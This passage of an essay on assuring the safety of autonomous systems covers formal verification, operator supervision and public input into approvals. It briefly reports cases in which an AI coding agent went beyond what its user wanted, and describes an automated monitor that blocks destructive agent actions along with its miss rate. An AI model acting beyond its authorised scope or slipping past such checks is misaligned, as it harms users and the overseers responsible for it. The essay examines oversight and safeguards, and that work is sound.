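| The front car hits a parked lorry and stops at once | 65.4 m |

Rain would probably lengthen the front car's stopping distance too, but the rear car can't rely on that, because the front car may have better tyres.

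An engineer could choose more pessimistic numbers, but a car that always allowed for ice, with braking of 1 m/s², would stay 206 metres behind the car in front, and other drivers would keep moving into the gap. Somebody has to decide which bad conditions the car must be ready for, and the proof doesn't help with that decision. IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard, lists the kinds of assumption that developers should consider for such models but leaves them to choose the values.

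The formula also relies on an accurate measurement of the gap. If the car's camera mistakes a white lorry for the sky, the software will correctly calculate the distance to another vehicle instead of the lorry.

### Faults that proofs have caught

The FAA developed ACAS X, a collision avoidance system that tells pilots to climb or descend. It looks up its advice in an enormous computer-generated table. In 2015 researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Johns Hopkins proved which advice is safe in which positions. "Safe" meant that two aircraft never come within both 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other, if the pilot follows the advice and the other aircraft keeps flying straight. The researchers then compared their result with the table in a development version of ACAS X and found situations in which its advice could bring the aircraft too close together. A simulation would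 have revealed these only if it had happened to include the right combination of heights and speeds.

Formal methods have also exposed faults in medical devices. Masci and colleagues, who included FDA staff, analysed the number-entry software of a commercial infusion pump, which delivers drugs into a vein. For some numbers the software ignored the decimal point, so a nurse who entered 100.1 would get 1,001. Nurses might use such a pump for months before anyone needed a number in that range.

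Formally verified software is already used in demanding settings. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold et al., 2023) lists more than 30 examples, including software for a shuttle at Paris's Roissy airport and for the Eurofighter jet. But verification has sometimes taken enormous effort, such as the 250 person-years it took for the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England.

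### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Verified software can still fail. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) looked for bugs in three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which all came with computer-checked proofs. In a distributed system, several computers hold copies of the same data and have to keep them consistent even if a machine crashes or messages arrive late. The protocols for doing this are notoriously hard to get right.

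The researchers read and tested the code, and spent more than eight months looking specifically for protocol bugs. They found no protocol bugs, but 16 bugs elsewhere.

Eleven of the bugs were in the code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Verdi, for example, regularly saved a copy of its data but erased the old copy before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps would lose the data. Chapar's design assumed a reliable network, but its servers sent messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them, so an old update could arrive again and overwrite a newer one.

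Two bugs were in specifications. IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once. The program did remove duplicate requests, but it still passed verification after the researchers disabled this feature by changing seven lines. If the requests were bank payments, a customer could pay twice and the proof would still be valid. IronFleet's developers knew about the gap but didn't consider it a bug, because they understood the requirement differently.

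The other three were in the verification tools. When the program that searches for proofs crashed, one of IronFleet's tools could report that the software had passed, even if it was plainly wrong. The fault was in a script that read the output of the parts that do the logical reasoning. Those parts had no known bugs.

Fonseca and colleagues also looked through a year of bug reports for four unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs, at least one in each. They warn against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems were larger and had many more users. Three prototypes are also a small sample. Still, eight months of searching without finding a protocol bug is good evidence that the proofs worked where they applied.

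The bugs were concentrated in a few hundred lines of connecting code, specifications and scripts, so reviewers know where to look. The researchers built tests for these parts that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. In a self-driving car, the equivalent places are where verified software receives sensor readings and sends commands to the brakes.

### What cheap proofs have changed

In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced proofs for 123 open-source software libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. Claude wrote the proofs. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), such work used to take experts years, but this project took a few weeks.

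Anthropic started with existing fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. It turned the expected result of each test into a statement about all inputs up to a certain size, and Claude tried to prove that statement. The technology news site OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that the proofs came to about 180 million lines. While writing them, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed. The fixes do not protect anyone still running an unpatched copy of those libraries.

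The proofs described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) cover 239 test programs that call the libraries, so they guarantee nothing about a function that none of those programs calls. They hold only for inputs under 64 megabytes and programs that do one thing at a time. They also apply to a model of Linux running on RISC-V processors. Most laptops and servers use other processors, such as x86, for which the same library becomes different machine code. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes x86 as notably harder to model, but has published a proof about a complete x86 program.

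Within those limits, the proofs show that a program will finish without crashing, misusing memory or failing one of its built-in checks, but not that it will give the right answer. An insulin pump could run for years without crashing and still calculate ten times the right dose. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that when software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should work, it rarely causes the failures that automated tools detect.

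Google DeepMind tried to prove a more ambitious property in November 2026. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that the company's AI agents proved the core cryptographic protections of the messaging system Signal, down to individual machine instructions. The proof covers a test program for one-to-one messaging and leaves out the rest of Signal's library, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). The researchers found no new flaws. Schneier (2026) notes in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* that they also ran the method on older versions with known flaws, and it found them. Every verification project should include a check like this, because a passing result is reassuring only if a flawed version would have failed.

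The software that runs a verified program can also contain bugs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes tests of a verified file-compression program. The tests exposed a serious memory error in the software that runs programs written in Lean, the language of the proof.

Now that AI can write proofs quickly, people have more reason to worry about what is being proved. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that the hard part is now writing the specification and choosing the model. They work for a company that sells help with both, but IronFleet's duplicate requests support their argument.

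### Why learned networks resist proof

Specialists can prove things about a small neural network, a program that learns its behaviour from examples. In 2017 Katz and colleagues at Stanford studied experimental networks meant to replace the table in a version of ACAS X for drones. Each network had 300 artificial neurons and took inputs such as the other aircraft's distance and speed, so the researchers could write requirements for particular ranges of those inputs. They proved that several requirements held and found that some networks violated others.

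Today's large AI models are many millions of times bigger, which makes proof harder, and their tasks are also hard to specify. A camera image is a list of perhaps a million brightness values. To turn "recognise a pedestrian" into a specification, somebody would have to define exactly which lists show a pedestrian, including a child in a dinosaur costume but excluding a life-size advertisement at a bus stop. If somebody could write that definition, there would be little need to train a network for the task.

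Researchers can prove a weaker property, for example that no slight change in brightness makes the network miss the pedestrian in a particular photograph. Such a proof is useful against camera noise, but it covers only images very close to ones people have already labelled.

"Do not deceive" is even harder to formalize. Whether a statement deceives depends on what the speaker believes, what the listener will conclude and what is true, and none of these is a variable in the software. A ban on false sentences would rule out fiction but still permit misleading omissions, such as Cruise's crash report, which left out that the car had dragged a pedestrian.

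A verification tool may be unable to express even a precise requirement. TLA+, a language for describing how systems behave over time, can state that something is eventually true or always true, for example that at most one traffic light is ever green. Wayne (2026), who teaches the language, warns in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that it can't express every property people care about. For example, it can't state that a robot has less than one chance in a million of hitting somebody. Other tools can handle probabilities, but people still have to supply the numbers.

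Engineers can partly avoid the problem by leaving the network unverified and proving something about a simpler program that supervises it. In a car, the network might propose how to drive while a small verified program blocks any command that would break the following-distance rule. That would protect passengers from an unsafe plan, as long as the car has measured the gap correctly. If another network measures the gap, engineers again face the problem of defining what it should recognise.

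### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a three-part design for getting much stronger safety assurance for powerful AI. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect the world, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then checks a proof that, according to the world model, the AI's actions meet the specification, or at least that the probability of a violation is below some limit.

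For an AI that schedules power stations, the world model would describe the power lines and how demand varies. The specification might forbid overloading any line for more than ten minutes. The AI would have to submit a proof with each schedule, and a simple checker would reject any schedule whose proof failed. The operators wouldn't need to know how the AI chose a schedule or what its goals were. ARIA, a British government research agency, is funding work in this direction. Its *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* describes a future in which people could trust AI in areas that now need human supervision at every step.

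Critics doubt that anyone can build a good enough world model. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that the proposal goes far beyond the models structural engineers use to design bridges. Engineers know how steel responds to a load, but nobody has an equally reliable model of how a new molecule affects the human body, or how a million people respond to persuasive messages. Some of the worst fears about AI involve these two cases. The specification is a problem too, since "causes no serious harm" is as hard to define as "does not deceive". An attacker might also tamper with the hardware, which would make one of the proof's assumptions false even though its logic still held.

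One supporter of formal verification replies to *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers should design systems whose safety people can verify, instead of verifying whatever they happen to have built. The supporter accepts that replacing today's technology could be very hard and even lead to deaths, but expects more mathematically capable AI to make it possible. Supporters also point out that bridges built to current design rules stand for a long time, so proving that a design follows such rules would already be useful. Anybody could check the proof without having to trust an expert who might be incompetent or corrupt, whereas Boeing's regulator relied on the company's own staff.

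The proofs of 2026 have largely answered the objection that this kind of work costs too much, but they are much weaker evidence that anyone can model the world. A processor's designers decide and write down what each instruction should do, so a model of the processor can be checked against that document. No such document exists for the human body. Guaranteed safe AI therefore looks promising for electricity grids and for the software that confines an AI system, but unpromising for a general assistant that talks to people about anything.

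Some supporters seem to be moving towards more tractable problems. *Can we secure AI with formal methods* (2025), a newsletter on guaranteed safe AI, announced that it would focus more directly on AI security. ARIA now divides its programme between long-term theory and applying existing methods to practical problems.

### What a specialist can sign for

A formal methods specialist can sign off on a stated property under stated assumptions. For the following car, the signed statement might read, "If the gap is at least the distance in the formula, both cars stay in their lane, and the figures for speed, reaction time, acceleration and braking are correct, this car will not hit the one in front." Other people have to vouch for the conditions. Vehicle engineers can measure braking on wet roads, and testers can check how accurately the sensors measure the gap. If nobody can show that the car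 brakes well enough in rain, the operating envelope should exclude rain.

Keles wants people to name the property they have proved and what they have proved it about, instead of calling software "formally verified". This matters because a proof may be about a simplified design. *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a proof by the blockchain developer Category that any transaction its system accepts can pay its fees. The proof took four person-weeks and was about a model of the system, so somebody still had to make sure that the program matched the model.

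A proof can depend on a long list of assumptions. The Ethereum Foundation examined a published proof about SP1, a system for checking computations cryptographically, and listed what its developers had proved and what they had assumed. Some assumptions were routine, such as that Lean's checker works. Others were specific to SP1, such as that its memory stays consistent. In their work on AI safety cases, Lee and colleagues also recommend checking whether the proof covers the properties that matter most. Other people still have to validate the specification and accept or refuse the remaining risk.

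A specialist who objects to a system because of a counterexample can show exactly how the failure happens, and others can try it on the real system, as they could by typing 100.1 into the infusion pump. That objection should hold up approval until somebody fixes the fault or shows that it can't occur outside the model. A failed attempt at a proof is much weaker grounds for delay. As Huang and colleagues explain, it shows only that the tool could not decide, and no tool can decide correctly for every program.

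## What do operators notice that designers do not?

Operators can help make an autonomous system safe in two ways. Before approval, they can try it out while other people watch for problems, as a nurse does when testing a new infusion pump in a mock ward. After approval, they can supervise it and step in if something goes wrong, as a safety driver does in a self-driving car. Being good at one is little evidence of being good at the other. In trials, operators find many faults that specialists miss, but they are poor at spotting a rare failure in a machine they have to watch for hours.

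### Expert inspections and user trials

Researchers have two main ways to find designs that lead people into mistakes. In an expert inspection, a design specialist checks the device against a list of principles, such as not making users memorise a lot of information. In a user trial, people who do the job carry out typical tasks while researchers record where they struggle. For example, in *A Summative Usability Evaluation of an Infusion Pump Through Simulation-Based Testing*, 12 nurses from two hospitals in Tianjin, China, operated a pump in a simulated intensive care unit while researchers counted difficulties, near misses and failed operations.

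*Leveraging Dual Usability Methods to Evaluate Clinical Decision Support* compares a user trial with an expert review of software that helps clinicians prevent blood clots in people with brain injuries. Users alone found 43 of the 66 problems, experts alone found 17, and both groups found 6. The average severity was about the same for each group, but every problem ranked severe or catastrophic came from the user trial. The experts mostly noticed inconsistent formatting and unclear wording, while the users more often found that the software gave too little evidence for its advice or got in the way of their work.

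A larger comparison, on a hospital information system, had a more even result. The table in *A combination of two methods for evaluating the usability* lists 163 problems found only by experts, 154 found only by users, and 106 found by both. The paper's text gives a much lower figure for the overlap, so the exact numbers are uncertain. Users found 33 inefficiencies that the experts missed, while the experts found only 8 that the users missed. Experts were better at finding problems related to errors and to learning the system.

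Differences between what operators and experts notice may not come from their roles, because two experts also notice different things. In *Validating Heuristic Analysis as an Effective Method for Identifying Human Factors Issues*, Cassano-Piché and Mbiti compared inspections of the same painkiller pump by specialists at two hospitals in the Toronto area. Each inspection took about seven hours. One specialist found 41 problems and the other 30, with 16 in common. Excluding problems that could have come up at only one hospital, for instance because the manufacturer had changed the design between inspections, the overlap was still only 37 per cent. The trade publication MedTech Intelligence describes a 2008 comparison in which nine teams did expert reviews and eight ran user trials. Sixty per cent of the problems were reported by only one team.

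A second reviewer of almost any kind would therefore add something, so low overlap alone doesn't prove that operators have special knowledge. The kinds of problems they find are better evidence, since users in both software studies were better at finding obstacles to the work itself. But on ordinary websites, experts have sometimes found far more problems than users, perhaps because a specialist can more easily imagine what a website visitor wants than what a nurse needs in an emergency.

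The specialists who inspected the painkiller pump did find dangerous faults. Nurses set the dose in milligrams, but the pump displayed the total it had delivered in millilitres. "Stop" and "suspend" shared a button, so a nurse who meant to pause the pump could lose all the settings. *A review of human factors and infusion pumps* (Herrero, Cano and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of more than 30,000 pumps in American veterans' hospitals, where one manufacturer's pump had five times as many use errors as the three others. Yet the review found only five published studies in which a hospital had evaluated infusion pumps in either of these ways before choosing one.

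A trial can reveal only problems that somebody runs into. According to *How many testers are needed to assure the usability of medical devices?*, the FDA has indicated that 15 users from each main group should be enough to find 90 to 97 per cent of usability problems. Whether that is right depends on how common the problems are. If each user has a probability p of running into a problem, the chance that at least one of n users does so is

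1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A test with 15 nurses has a 96 per cent chance of revealing a design flaw that causes one nurse in five to make a mistake. For a flaw that affects one nurse in a hundred, the chance is only 14 per cent, and the testers would need about 300 nurses to be 95 per cent sure of seeing it. In a large hospital, that flaw could still cause a mistake every week.

### Trying out weapons with ordinary troops

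In a laboratory, engineers can test one piece of equipment at a time, in good condition and with its designers nearby. Operational tests and large exercises add other units' equipment, unreliable radio links and crowded airspace, and can reveal faults in how the pieces work together.

The American Patriot system, which shoots down missiles and aircraft, relies partly on a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft send in reply to a ground station. This identification system performed very poorly during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The same weakness had appeared in many training exercises, so the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, was not surprised by the failure, but it was "puzzled" that nobody had mustered enough support for a proper fix. The problem was found in training but not repaired in time, as also happened after a Boeing test pilot took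 more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator.

Exercises also miss rare faults, for the same reason that trials with nurses do. An exercise with 500 flights has about a 5 per cent chance of revealing a fault that affects one flight in 10,000. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 missions in the first 30 days of the Iraq war, during which such a fault would be expected to occur about four times.

### The safety driver in Tempe

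Supervising a machine is hard partly because there is usually nothing to do. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, at 45 miles per hour (72 km/h) when a woman began pushing her bicycle across the road, away from any crossing. The car hit and killed her.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last few seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

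- About 6 seconds before the impact, the safety driver looked down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show.
- At 5.6 seconds, the car's sensors detected the woman. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. With each change it discarded the record of where she had been, so it never correctly predicted her path.
- At 1.2 seconds, the software registered that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait for one second before braking hard, in case the alarm was false and to let the driver take over.
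- At about 1 second, the driver looked up.
- When the waiting period ended, it was too late to avoid the crash. Uber had programmed the car not to brake as hard as it was allowed to if this would only soften an impact.
- At 0.02 seconds, the driver began to steer away.

An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, which the NTSB concluded would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing one. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed the sensors worked perfectly, that braking system avoided hitting the woman in 17 of 20 variations and slowed the car to below 10 miles per hour in the rest.

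About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. On the fatal trip, the operator spent nearly a third of the time looking down, once for 26.5 seconds.

She had broken a clear rule, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. But her carelessness alone does not explain the crash. She had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode, and Uber had rewarded her for good performance. The NTSB reviewed research from aviation, shipping and industry and concluded that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. It also concluded that they get worse at it as failures become rarer, which means that improving the car can make its supervisor less dependable.

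Human supervisors catch some failures. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* mentions 37 earlier crashes and incidents with Uber's test cars. In one, a safety driver took control to avoid a head-on collision, but the car then hit something else. After the death in Tempe, Uber put a second operator back in each car and installed cameras that raise an alert when the driver looks away for several seconds.

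Uber's operators also knew to expect people crossing in the middle of a block. They told investigators that this happened occasionally, and Uber's training covered it, but the designers had not built the software to anticipate it. Uber could have asked its operators what the car was likely to meet and fixed the software before testing it on public roads, but it relied on them to stay alert instead.

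### The Patriot crews in Iraq

Distraction doesn't explain the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the symbol on the battery crew's screen showed a missile coming straight at them. The jet did not answer the identification signal, most likely because of a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both people on board.

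The crew had followed the rules. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were broad enough to cover types used worldwide, and a descending jet happened to fit them. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system, but had given them little practice in recognising false alarms. Some of their communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so they had little other information about what was in the sky. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed.

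On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, FlightGlobal reported. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had practised mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied".

Patriot crews in Iraq also had a statistical reason to doubt their alarms. They faced nine enemy ballistic missiles among 41,000 friendly flights. If the software had mistaken one friendly flight in 5,000 for a missile, it would have been right about 99.98 per cent of them and still produced about eight false alarms, nearly as many as the real ones. That error rate is invented, but the Defense Science Board also said that with so many aircraft, even a very unlikely failure could lead to a shootdown.

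The fast, automatic procedure had a good reason behind it. The crews engaged all nine missiles, and none did any damage. A crew that stopped to question every alarm might have let one through. The board still recommended giving operators more control, along with new software, displays and training. Those additions matter at least as much as the control, because the crew that shot down the Tornado already had the power to hold fire but had little information that would have made them use it.

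### Doctors with a wrong second opinion

Experiments can measure how often people accept bad advice from a machine, a tendency called automation bias. Accident reports can't, because nobody investigates the occasions when people reject the advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, so that the radiologists would trust them. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

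*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* similarly studied nine people reading brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. On some scans, the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there.

| Reader's experience | Mammograms graded correctly: right suggestion | Mammograms graded correctly: wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated unremarkable: no AI | Brain scans rated unremarkable: false AI finding |
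|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both experiments. It seems to have protected the most experienced readers of brain scans completely, but each percentage for the scans comes from only 30 readings. In the mammogram experiment, even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

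Nearly a third of the later mammogram suggestions were wrong, probably far more than a hospital would accept from a real product. A more accurate product would mislead doctors less often, but they might also trust it more.

*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports similar results for chest X-rays, where clinicians followed wrong advice even when researchers had told them the system was unreliable. In pathology, an AI assistant improved readers' overall performance but misled them on hard cases. A hospital could therefore have good reason to use such software and still be wrong to rely on its doctors to catch the software's mistakes.

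### Permission requests from AI agents

AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, have given many programmers the same job as the safety driver. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked its user for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of these requests and over time stopped paying close attention to what they were approving. The company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 per cent.

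A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless. To find out whether people would notice a dangerous one, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers to work on code in a test environment. At some point, each tester saw a request to run a plainly dangerous command, and only 143 (13.6 per cent) refused. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

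Fatigue or habit probably explains the decline. The testers may have been less careful than they would have been with their own code, but the stakes were just as low at the start of a session as at the end, so low stakes alone don't explain why performance fell.

Users also supervise differently as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code work without individual approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent for users with roughly 750 sessions of experience. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, at about 9 per cent of work steps compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every step to intervening when something goes wrong. That is a sensible way to supervise work that a person can undo,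 but an agent can delete a database before anyone interrupts it.

People reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents but only 3 per cent of its requests for individual permissions. Some of those rejections must reflect taste rather than faults. Still, people reviewing a plan make one decision about what they want done, which they know better than anyone, while people reviewing permission requests make dozens of decisions about technical details.

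Anthropic responded by handing most approvals to another AI model. This automatic check lets safe actions through and blocks ones that look destructive, irreversible or outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In August 2026, Anthropic made this the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. Codex, OpenAI's competing agent, has a mode called Auto-review.

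In the experiment with paid testers, Anthropic's check blocked 89.0 per cent of the dangerous commands. It blocked 800 that a tester approved, while testers blocked only 6 that it let through. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked only to 89.6 per cent.

These are Anthropic's figures about its own product, and the check did worse in an earlier test, missing 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger correctly but treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) may not want the agent to overwrite the project's history. The user can easily say whether they want that if the agent asks clearly and doesn't bury the question among 50 others. Anthropic still recommends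 that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Should operators have a veto?

If operators can only advise, nobody may act on what they report, as happened after exercises exposed the Patriot's identification problem. A veto would force managers to deal with the problem before going ahead. Operators also know the work, and they may take the blame when it goes wrong. The safety driver in Tempe was convicted of a crime, while prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. It seems unfair to hold operators responsible for a machine without giving them a say in whether they can control it.

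But operators who use a veto all day get tired of it, and each refusal slows down work they are under pressure to finish. Many give up the veto, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. Operators also see too little to judge rare failures, just as the Nimrod aircraft's 30 years in service were weak evidence about rare accidents.

Operators also do not bear all the consequences of their decisions. The Patriot crew believed a missile was coming at them, so their own safety gave them a reason to fire, but they hit a Tornado and killed its crew. Porters who fear for their jobs might likewise veto a delivery robot that would help patients.

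Most of these objections apply to supervising a system already in service. They are much weaker against letting operators veto a system before approval, when a few well-rested operators have just tried it on their own tasks and have time to explain what went wrong. They should be able to hold up approval over a specific, demonstrable problem, such as two alarms that they can't tell apart. If the safety case relies on operators taking over within four seconds, they should be able to block approval by showing in a realistic trial that they can't. A general feeling that the machine is unsafe should be heard, but it shouldn't be enough to block approval. A successful trial shouldn't count as evidence about rare failures, because the operators probably never saw one.

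Operators are most dependable at finding problems that interfere with ordinary work, if they can try the system under realistic conditions. Once it is in service, they can catch a failure if it develops slowly enough, if they have information from outside the system, and if they aren't also checking hundreds of harmless actions. They should keep the power to stop the system, since an unnecessary stop often does little harm. But before anyone accepts "a human will intervene" as a safeguard in a safety case, the developer should measure how often operators do intervene, by inserting fake failures into normal shifts, as Anthropic did with its dangerous command, and counting how many they catch.

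## What do affected laypeople add to an approval?

People who live alongside an autonomous system often know about harms its designers have never seen, such as a driverless car stopped across a fire station's exit. They also have views about which risks are worth taking. If somebody else's machine puts them in danger, they have some claim to a say in whether it runs.

Affected people's knowledge, values and claim to a say each support a different role in an approval. Their knowledge is evidence that a reviewer can check, and a regulator can measure their values with a survey. Even someone who knows nothing about the machine and holds unusual views has a claim to a say. No survey can satisfy that claim, because it is a claim to some power over the decision.

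### What San Francisco's firefighters recorded

In late May 2022, San Francisco's emergency managers began to notice 911 calls about driverless cars blocking traffic lanes. *San Francisco Comments on the Draft Resolution* (Tumlin, Chang and Hillis, 2023) lists 24 reported incidents in January 2023, 29 in February, 93 in March and 87 in April. In one incident, a Waymo car drove into a construction site and stopped just short of an open trench where city employees were working.

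By 7 August 2023, firefighters had written about 50 reports of their own that year, according to *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues, 2023). Driverless cars had stopped in front of fire engines, driven into emergency scenes and blocked the way out of fire stations. The department filed these as "Unusual Occurrence" reports until June, when it renamed the form "Autonomous Vehicle Incident" (Mission Local, 2023).

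Firefighters are experts on fires, but most know no more about self-driving software than other residents do. Their reports were more useful than complaints on social media because they had a form to fill in and a senior officer who read it.

The city had the best public evidence that driverless cars were blocking streets, because nobody else was publishing any. State regulators tracked collisions but not blocked streets, according to Firehouse's *San Francisco Chief Irked with Robotaxis Tangling with Firefighters*, and the companies did not disclose how often their cars stopped unexpectedly. But the city couldn't show how common the problem was per mile. Part of the increase in reports must have come from extra driving, since driverless passenger mileage in California grew from under 10,000 miles a quarter before December 2022 to more than 672,000 the next summer. Still, the number of blocked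 streets matters to fire crews whatever the rate per mile.

The city wanted the state to limit paid driverless rides rather than ban them. It asked the state to keep the rides out of downtown and rush hour at first, let the fleets grow in steps, and collect data on blockages.

### How the state weighed the reports

The California Public Utilities Commission rejected those limits in August 2023, after six and a half hours of public comment, as Ionescu (2023) reports in *California Approves Autonomous Cars Over Local Concerns*. Mission Local (2023) reported before the vote that one commissioner had been a lawyer for Cruise until 2021 and did not intend to step aside.

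The California Public Utilities Commission's *Resolution TL-19144* (2023) explains why the commission approved Waymo's permit. The commission agreed that blocked emergency crews were a hazard, but called the city's reports "anecdotes" and found them too weak to change its decision. It also declined to narrow the area and hours that the DMV had approved, because the DMV judges whether the cars can drive safely. The commission's own review mostly considered whether Waymo had a reasonable plan for protecting passengers. A person waiting for a delayed ambulance is not a passenger, so neither agency's review covered this danger.

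The commission had better reason to reject the city's crash statistics. The city had calculated that Waymo's cars were in more injury collisions per mile than human drivers, based on about 1.9 million miles of driving and, apparently, two collisions. In one, another car rear-ended a Waymo waiting at a red arrow. In the other, Waymo said its car made no contact. Even if both had been Waymo's fault, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the collision rate would run from about 13 to 380 per 100 million miles. A state appeals court also rejected the city's figure when it upheld the permit in January 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Waymo’s San Francisco Robotaxi Expansion Gets Court’s Safety Nod* (2025).

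The firefighters' reports deserve consideration even though the crash rate is weak evidence. A report that a driverless car blocked a fire engine on a particular date is very good evidence that this can happen, though poor evidence of how often it does. The commission complained that data was missing, and it could have made Waymo's permit conditional on providing that data.

The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) did later require companies to report details of each stalled car. By then Cruise had lost its permits over an incident in which one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. In April 2026, new state rules gave local emergency officials the power to order driverless cars out of an area. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize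 Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes and respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds. The DMV can also now limit the size of a fleet, much as the city had asked in 2023.

Driverless cars still get in the way of emergency crews and other traffic. A fire department spokesman told ABC7 San Francisco that the department had 31 internal reports, some describing a fire engine nose to nose with a Waymo that had detected the siren and stopped (*SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response*, 2026). On 4 July 2026, several Waymo cars ran out of battery power in holiday traffic and had to be towed. Later that month, a San Francisco congressman proposed federal standards (Pho, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*, 2026). In November, transport officials in San Diego were still asking for more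 local control (Murga, *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*, 2026).

### Symptoms that doctors overlook

Medicine has better measurements of what laypeople notice. In 2015, Di Maio and colleagues compared questionnaires from 1,090 cancer patients in three drug trials with their doctors' records of the same six side effects, such as nausea and constipation. Doctors had not recorded between 41 and 74 per cent of the cases patients reported, depending on the side effect. Even when patients said they had a side effect "very much", doctors missed between 13 and 50 per cent of cases.

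In an earlier study of lung cancer patients, Basch and colleagues found that patients' reports matched their day-to-day health more closely than clinicians' reports did, but clinicians' reports better predicted emergencies and death. A safety review that uses only one of these sources would miss information the other could supply.

Listening to patients may also help them live longer. In a later trial at one New York hospital, Basch's team randomly assigned 766 people with advanced cancer to usual care or to reporting their symptoms online. Nurses received an alert when a symptom was severe or getting worse. Median survival was 31.2 months in the reporting group and 26.0 months in the usual-care group. One hospital's result may not hold elsewhere, but the design is worth copying for autonomous devices because each report went to someone who could act on it.

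### When risk moves to somebody else

In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) argue that a lower death toll doesn't settle whether a system is acceptable. In their example, a driverless fleet halves road deaths, but everyone it still kills is a child getting on or off a school bus. They also quote a less extreme case from another researcher, in which a car saves 1,000 occupants but kills 100 extra pedestrians. It saves 900 lives overall, but the pedestrians never agreed to the exchange and gain little from it.

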